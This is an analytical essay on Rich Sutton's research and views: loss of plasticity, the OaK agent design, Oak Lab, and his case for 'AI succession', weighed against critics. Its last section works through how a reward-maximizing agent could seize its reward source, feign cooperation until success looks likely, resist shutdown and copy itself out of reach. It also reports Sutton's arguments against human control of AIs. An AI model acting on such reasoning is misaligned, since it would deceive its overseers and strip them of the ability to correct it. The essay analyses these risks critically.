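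In a second test, the group gave a network five kinds of image to recognize and added five more at a time until there were 100. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it reduced accuracy, and by the end the older network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

The problem was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that companies also use to train language models. When the group changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt.

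The test closest to a live stream used handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each of 800 tasks. The network received each task's 60,000 images one at a time and only once, with no signal when the task changed. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. Networks of every size tested lost plasticity, though larger ones lost less.

Part of the explanation is that many of the networks' internal units had become dormant, producing almost no output, and others had become too similar to one another. The random weights at the start of training give the units variety, but standard backpropagation, the usual way of correcting a network's weights, doesn't restore that variety as it is lost.

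Continual backpropagation replaces it by restarting a few units as training goes on. It tracks how useful each unit is:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here u is the unit's usefulness, h is its output, and Σ|w| adds up the sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output is close to zero or its outgoing weights are very small. From time to time, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the restarted unit doesn't disturb the network's current outputs. It then doesn't restart that unit again until the unit has had time to learn. In the test with 100 kinds of image, the algorithm restarted about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

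This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that test and gave the best results on ImageNet. With a small amount of L2 regularization, which pulls weights toward zero, it also kept the robot improving through all 50 million steps at constant friction.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component. Their results don't fully support this, because L2 regularization alone, which adds no randomness, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well for the robot, whose network weights became too small for it to settle on good behaviour.

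Later work has confirmed the problem but not settled on a solution. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit once it has effectively stopped firing. They report better results than competing methods, which they found much more sensitive to the choice of settings. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, a follow-up that Sutton co-wrote, propose resetting individual weights instead of whole units. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) provides evidence that deep networks made only of linear units don't lose plasticity, and looks for more capable networks that behave similarly.

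It is still unclear how much this matters for the largest models. Dohare and colleagues could not afford a systematic study of large language models, and they note that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. They also did not show a cure for forgetting. In the test with 100 kinds of image, they kept training on the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His proposed cure combines continual backpropagation with a learned step size for every weight, and he hopes to get it working over the next couple of years.

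### How OaK would work

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's current version of the design in step 11. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop following it. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about the results of following its options.

In his MIT lecture, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys. Suppose the baby shakes a rattle by accident and notices the sound. The sound is a feature, and OaK would create a subtask of making that sound again. By trial and error, the baby learns an option for reaching for the rattle, grasping it, shaking it, and stopping when it sounds. The subtask counts ordinary rewards along the way, so a painful way of getting the sound scores worse than an easy one.

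The baby then learns a model of the option, which predicts that, from the middle of the rug, the option will take a few seconds and end with a rattle in hand and a noise in the room. If noise tends to bring a parent, the baby can now plan to crawl to the toy box, shake the rattle and get picked up, without imagining each muscle movement. Adults plan a flight between cities in much the same way.

The agent keeps checking which of its features, subtasks, options and models are useful. If a model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it, along with its option and subtask, and tries a different feature. New features can build on old ones, and Sutton expects this to lead the agent to increasingly abstract ideas without a person supplying them.

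No one has yet built OaK at scale. In September 2025, three years after the plan appeared, Hemmadi reported that Sutton was still working on step 1. Other researchers have worked on later steps, as the plan intended, but the complete design depends on the early ones. Sutton told his MIT audience in May 2026 that he had no large-scale examples to show, mainly because reliable continual learning did not exist yet. According to the blogger galtay's summary of a 2025 talk, Sutton said that some parts of OaK seemed finished, but that for others he had many ideas and no specific proposal.

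Some reinforcement learning researchers think OaK violates the bitter lesson. On the podcast TalkRL after that talk, Jake Beck and Alex Goldie objected that Sutton warns against building in structure and then builds in subtasks, options and planning. They would give a system enough data and a flexible enough network, and let it discover these abilities if it needs them.

Sutton can reply that OaK contains no facts about any particular world, only a method for learning them. But he also defends self-made subtasks as an insight into our own mental life, and "The Bitter Lesson" teaches researchers to distrust human intuition about how minds work. If OaK works, it will have to be because its structure makes good use of more computing power.

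### Openmind, Keen and Oak Lab

Several organizations have taken up the plan since DeepMind left. Sutton and two former DeepMind colleagues, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin, pledged to carry it out through the non-profit Openmind Research Institute, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). Openmind supports young researchers who want to follow their own scientific interests. In September 2023 Sutton also joined Keen Technologies, a startup that the video game developer John Carmack founded to pursue artificial general intelligence.

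On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton praised Carmack but wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) describes the company's goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs.

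Oak Lab says its algorithms learn from a live stream without storing or replaying data. This is difficult because correcting a whole network after a single example can damage what it has already learned. Companies usually avoid the problem by combining many examples into each update. An algorithm that didn't need large batches would be valuable for a household robot, for example, which would have only its own experience to learn from. But Oak Lab's statement gives no measured results.

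Javed concedes that the 20-watt goal is impossible with today's technology, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power. He thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years but only a tenfold gain in five. At that rate, an agent that reaches 20 watts in ten years would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Javed believes the right algorithm could already use less than that, but he and Sutton have not demonstrated one.

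### Are language models only a quarter of intelligence?

Sutton considers large language models a scientific breakthrough, but says the skilled use of language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He offers no way to calculate that share. His reasons for thinking the models lack most of intelligence are easier to examine.

Sutton's main complaint is that a language model can take account of what a user tells it, but its weights stay fixed while people use it. He also argues that these models depend on human knowledge, which is limited. Generating artificial data doesn't solve this, in his view, because any simulated world is far smaller and simpler than the real one. Javed adds that people still have to decide what good artificial data looks like. His example is a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. The drone could learn from its own flights, but to produce artificial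 data for it, engineers would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it. Sutton also told Patel that language models have no real goal, because predicting the next word does not change the world.

The last point no longer describes the leading models, because laboratories now train them partly by reinforcement learning, which gives them a goal in Sutton's sense. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) forecast that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. Part of that forecast is coming true in these models, though Sutton calls them a dead end.

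The most striking evidence that AI can do more than fluently imitate existing text comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

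Sutton replies that in mathematics the rules are given. A program knows what each step in a proof does, just as a chess program knows how the pieces move, while an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions will do. He also says that no AI system has learned a world model and then planned with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did both in Atari games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend. Still, the experts who had spent years on the conjecture also knew the rules of mathematics and had not proved it, so finding the proof must have taken a good deal of intelligence.

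Software work is a harder case for Sutton, because a model often has to run a program to find out what it does. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human would need, for models to complete it half the time. The estimate was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Those tasks have checkable answers, which makes them tidier than most jobs, but METR also found improvement on work that is hard to score.

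Models do all this with fixed weights, by keeping track of what they have tried and what happened. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reply to the interview, argues that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model never changes. A model that keeps good notes might learn a client's preferences well enough.

Javed doubts that notes are enough for deeper changes. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. He thinks AI systems need the same ability to rebuild a skill from its foundations, which would mean changing their weights. He acknowledges that some commercial models receive updates from their users' data, but these updates pool many people's experience and don't adapt the network to one person.

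Success on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours does not show whether a network with fixed weights that keeps notes would continue to improve over years in the same job. Comparing it with an agent whose weights keep changing would help, but Sutton does not yet have a large-scale OaK agent.

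## Sutton's case for AI succession and the objections to it

Sutton expects that someone will eventually build minds more capable than ours, and he has been telling audiences how to prepare for them since at least 2015. He uses the term "AI succession" for the passing of power and leadership from present-day humans to AI or to humans augmented by it. He predicts this will happen and thinks people should welcome it. These two claims need separate arguments, since a person could expect succession and dread it.

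### The forecast

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton based the forecast on four premises: no government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will go past the human level to superintelligence; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, so the forecast would also come true if people with enhanced minds, rather than machines, ran the world.

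Sutton was a little less certain ten years earlier. In *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides for a 2015 talk, he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He put the chance of it ever arriving at only about 90%, because humanity might destroy itself first. He already thought that nobody could forbid or control it, because it was too valuable and too many independent actors would pursue it.

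Patel accepted all four premises, but they are not equally strong. The lack of a world government makes limits on AI harder to agree on, but not impossible. Countries with no common government agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, Amii's counterpart in Montreal, writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that a treaty on AI would need a common interest and a way to check that everyone complies. Checking is hard because software is easy to hide. But only a few companies supply the advanced chips that train the largest models, and governments could require chips that run only approved code.

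Bengio concedes that such controls could fail if training became vastly cheaper. Oak Lab's planned 20-watt agent would help make training that cheap, so Sutton's premise will look stronger if his own research succeeds.

Sutton also sets no deadline for succession, so a treaty that held for 50 years would not refute him. It would still matter a great deal to the people alive in those years, and it would give researchers time to influence what kind of succession followed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* supports Sutton's aim of steering toward good futures but rejects his assumption that humans will never coordinate.

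There is less dispute about whether superintelligence is possible. Sutton argued in 2015 that people are biological machines, so engineers can eventually learn how they work and improve on them with materials evolution never had. Bengio also sees no scientific reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible.

The link between intelligence and power is harder to judge. Among people it is loose, since power also depends on wealth, law, weapons and how many followers a person has. It looks much tighter between species, where the gaps in intelligence are larger. Chimpanzees, for example, have no say in what happens to their forests. Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* shows that Bengio accepts the link and is worried because of it.

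At a 2023 conference in Toronto, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected that the historical record has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance. But a more capable species can destroy a weaker one in pursuit of something else, without wanting to rule over it. Hunters wiped out the great auk, a flightless seabird, for its meat and feathers.

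### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton told Patel that he was trying to be realistic about the future and then to ask how people should feel about it. He sometimes merges the two steps. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he suggests that the universe was bound to produce AI sooner or later, and concludes that people should embrace it. Inevitability alone can't justify embracing it. Everyone's death is inevitable, which is a good reason to prepare for it but no reason to be pleased about it. If succession is coming, people should likewise prepare for it and not waste effort trying to stop it, but they would need a further argument to take pride in it.

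Sutton argues partly from the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four stages, in which stars, planets, life and now designed beings appear. Animals and plants are replicators, able to copy themselves without understanding how they work. People make intelligent beings whenever they have children, but they can't explain how a child's intelligence works. Sutton thinks the makers of a designed mind will understand it and so be able to change it much faster and in more ways, and that designed minds could then design others.

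A transition can be enormous and still be bad, as the asteroid strike was for the dinosaurs. The contrast between design and replication is also less sharp than Sutton suggests, partly because of his own bitter lesson. His 2015 slides recommend "meta-design", in which researchers design only general principles and leave the rest to data and computation. The makers of such an agent would understand how it learned but not necessarily what it had learned. Bengio sees this as a danger in today's deep learning, because engineers design how a system learns but may not detect the intentions it acquires.

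Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship doesn't settle the matter, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand them power. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who holds power, and that attitudes to change depend on how good one thinks things are now. He thinks things are "pretty bad", and that humanity may be the best thing there has been but has a far from perfect record.

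Patel pressed Sutton with another example. A Russian who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted before supporting them. This seems right, because bad conditions lower the standard a replacement has to meet, but people still need to check whether it meets that standard.

Patel proposed treating AI as sensible parents treat their children, whose careers they don't plan but whom they try to raise to be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values everyone can agree on, and he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's way. Patel pointed out that parents teach their children values without waiting for universal agreement.

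Reinforcement learning makes Sutton's position harder to hold. An agent needs a reward, and somebody has to choose either the reward or the process that generates it, so even a designer who wants to leave the agent free has made a choice about what it will pursue.

By the end of the conversation, Sutton had accepted that people might teach general principles, and he added that change should be voluntary. About ten minutes earlier he had called it inevitable. Change can be both voluntary and inevitable, up to a point. Nobody had to buy a smartphone, but it was easy to predict that most people would. But a choice is voluntary only if people who refuse can still have a tolerable life, and Sutton predicts that those who refuse augmentation will lose resources and power to those who accept it. Protecting them would require laws and someone able to enforce those laws against more intelligent beings.

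### Sharing power and the fear of control

The 2015 slides end with what Sutton calls the hard problem, sharing power. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He argues that slavery is wrong and makes enemies, so people who create superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. He instead asks people to lose their sense of entitlement, include AIs in their circle of empathy, and set up social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms for living with them. He adds that conventional humans will inevitably be less important.

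In Toronto in 2023, Sutton proposed treating some AIs more as citizens than as tools, though he excluded systems such as self-driving cars. He asked who has the authority to decide an AI's goals, and he thought it arrogant to presume human goals are the best. He saw no need for AI's goals to match ours perfectly, since people live together with different goals. He also warned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors.

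His definition of slavery doesn't fit every obedient AI. An agent whose reward comes from helping people is not working against its will when it helps them. Designers coerce an agent if they give it other goals and then try to restrain it, so the argument is a good reason to get the goals right from the start. Someone might still object to creating a being that wants to serve, but they would need a different argument, about which minds it is right to create.

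Since then, Sutton has focused more on politics. In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control, which could become authoritarian or slow everything down. His examples, reported in The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*, are pausing AI development, imposing safety requirements and restricting computing power. He compared these to restrictions on speech and to tariffs.

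His alternative is decentralized cooperation, in which many people and organizations make their own decisions and work together where it suits them. The Openmind institute is his model, since it gives its research away and no country can control the results. He would also rather change the AIs' environment than the AIs themselves, so that cooperation comes naturally to them. In Singapore he called the development of AI an "unalloyed good", but three months later he told Patel that succession could have bad outcomes.

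Wang (2025) reports in *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* that Sutton compares AI with an economy, where people with different goals and abilities work together. Economies, however, depend on central authority, in the form of courts and police, to enforce contracts and prevent theft. They also depend on a rough balance of power. Bengio observes that deals hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and he cites the European conquest of the Americas as a case where one side had that confidence. Sutton's forecast strengthens this objection, because if the most intelligent beings gain power over everyone else, as he predicts, the balance will not last.

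Sutton expects many AI minds rather than one, so they might restrain one another, but that would not necessarily protect people. Britain, France and Spain were rivals in North America for centuries, and Indigenous peoples there still lost most of their land.

In Shanghai in September 2025, Sutton also said that certain people and organizations exaggerate and stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some probably do, since a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Bengio makes the opposite accusation, that many who want to go faster are rich individuals and corporate lobbies with money at stake. Sutton himself now has a company trying to build these agents, but none of these interests determines how dangerous the agents would be.

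In his essay, Bengio writes of a small minority who would welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence over humanity, and he fears that one of them could simply give an AI the goal of preserving itself. He does not name Sutton, although the two lectured in the same Singapore series in 2025. Sutton does not describe his own hopes that way. In the summer of 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an investor asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," he replied, and said the world would become more exciting for them. His answer is consistent with his 2015 slides, since people can become less important without becoming irrelevant, but he did not explain what would secure their place once they had lost power.

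Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports his advice that Alberta should aim to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". The institute also published *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, a talk he gave at its 2025 conference. In both cases it presents the views as his and takes no position on succession. Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski co-wrote the Alberta Plan, which holds that greater intelligence will be good for the world, but a person can believe that and still want humans to stay in charge. Neither is known to have endorsed or rejected succession.

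### Could an agent seize control of its reward?

Cooperation with AIs will depend on their goals, which in reinforcement learning start with the reward. In their forecast of an "era of experience", Silver and Sutton sketch a way to keep the reward in line with a user's wishes. The user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a reward for the agent to maximize. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination to maximize that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of feedback could correct misalignment this way.

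Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on giving such agents safe goals, thinks the plan would fail. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that a step counter attached to a paint shaker will record plenty of steps. A capable agent might also force its user to exercise, or threaten the examiner who marks the user's Spanish test. User feedback does not solve this, because the agent could coerce the user into reporting satisfaction. Continually adjusting the combination of measurements does not help either if every combination is dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough.

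The basic difficulty is that the agent receives its reward as a number, and it may get more reward by controlling the source of that number than by doing the job. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step by working honestly and could earn 1 by taking control of the source. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of r at every step is worth r/(1 − γ) in total, so honest work is worth 80 and control is worth 100. If people switch off an agent that tries and fails, the attempt is worth 100 times its chance of success, so the agent does better to try only once that chance exceeds 80%. Until then, it would keep working and look perfectly cooperative.

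An agent that had taken control would also have a reason to stop anyone from taking it back. As Bengio notes, this could give it an unintended goal of self-preservation.

Engineers usually deal with a badly chosen reward by running the agent, seeing what goes wrong, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well today. But an agent that plans well enough will foresee being switched off and try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding its intentions until it can't be stopped.

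Even a well-chosen reward might not be enough. An agent plans using its value function, which may be wrong in situations the agent has never met. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they have learned to value other things. That is good for the person, but in an AI it would mean that the designers' reward no longer determined what the agent was trying to do. Temporal-difference learning corrects a value only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself beyond its designers' reach.

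Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with a co-author of a paper on this problem, covers several possible remedies. One is to make agents short-sighted. If taking control of the reward takes ten steps without any reward, an agent with γ at 0.99 still values success at about 90, more than the 80 it gets from honest work. With γ at 0.5, it values success at only 0.002, against 1.6 for honest work, so it has no reason to try. But such an agent would be useless for the long projects Silver and Sutton have in mind, such as improving someone's health over many months. Another remedy is to have agents imitate people, which Sutton has long opposed as a foundation for AI.

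Silver offered a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He imagines an AI told to make paperclips that might cover the world with them. If its overall goal were human well-being, he says, it would notice people's distress and change course, but he adds that an enormous amount of research remains to be done. Sutton is more dismissive. In a talk that Byrnes also quotes, he notes that these AIs don't exist yet and asks whether the threat comes from them or from our suspicion of an unfamiliar "other".

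Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton's paper itself makes predictions about AIs that don't exist yet, based on the AIs' algorithms. If this method can show what future agents will be able to do, it can also show how they might go wrong. His argument on this point is stronger than theirs. He is less convincing when he claims to be almost certain that a friendly-seeming agent of this kind would be faking. It is still unclear whether agents trained with reward come to want the reward itself, a question also discussed in Cohen's interview. An agent that wanted something else might not interfere with the source of its reward, but what it wanted could be just as harmful.

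Byrnes also argues that people could try to build AIs that care about human welfare. He thinks Sutton wrongly assumes that the only alternative to building superintelligence as fast as possible is a permanent global dictatorship that forbids it. Sutton denies that he is arguing for human extinction, and Byrnes accepts that Sutton is mistaken rather than malicious.

In April 2025, Byrnes thought language models were less exposed to these problems because they took most of their behaviour from human writing. But he added that, to the extent their abilities came from reinforcement learning, small and growing amounts of callous behaviour were already appearing. Laboratories have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so the danger may arise even if nobody builds OaK.

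Sutton said in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades. In that time, governments might create the legal and political mechanisms for sharing power that he called for in 2015. If language models become superintelligent much sooner, those mechanisms may not exist yet, and people would have little say in whether the change was voluntary.
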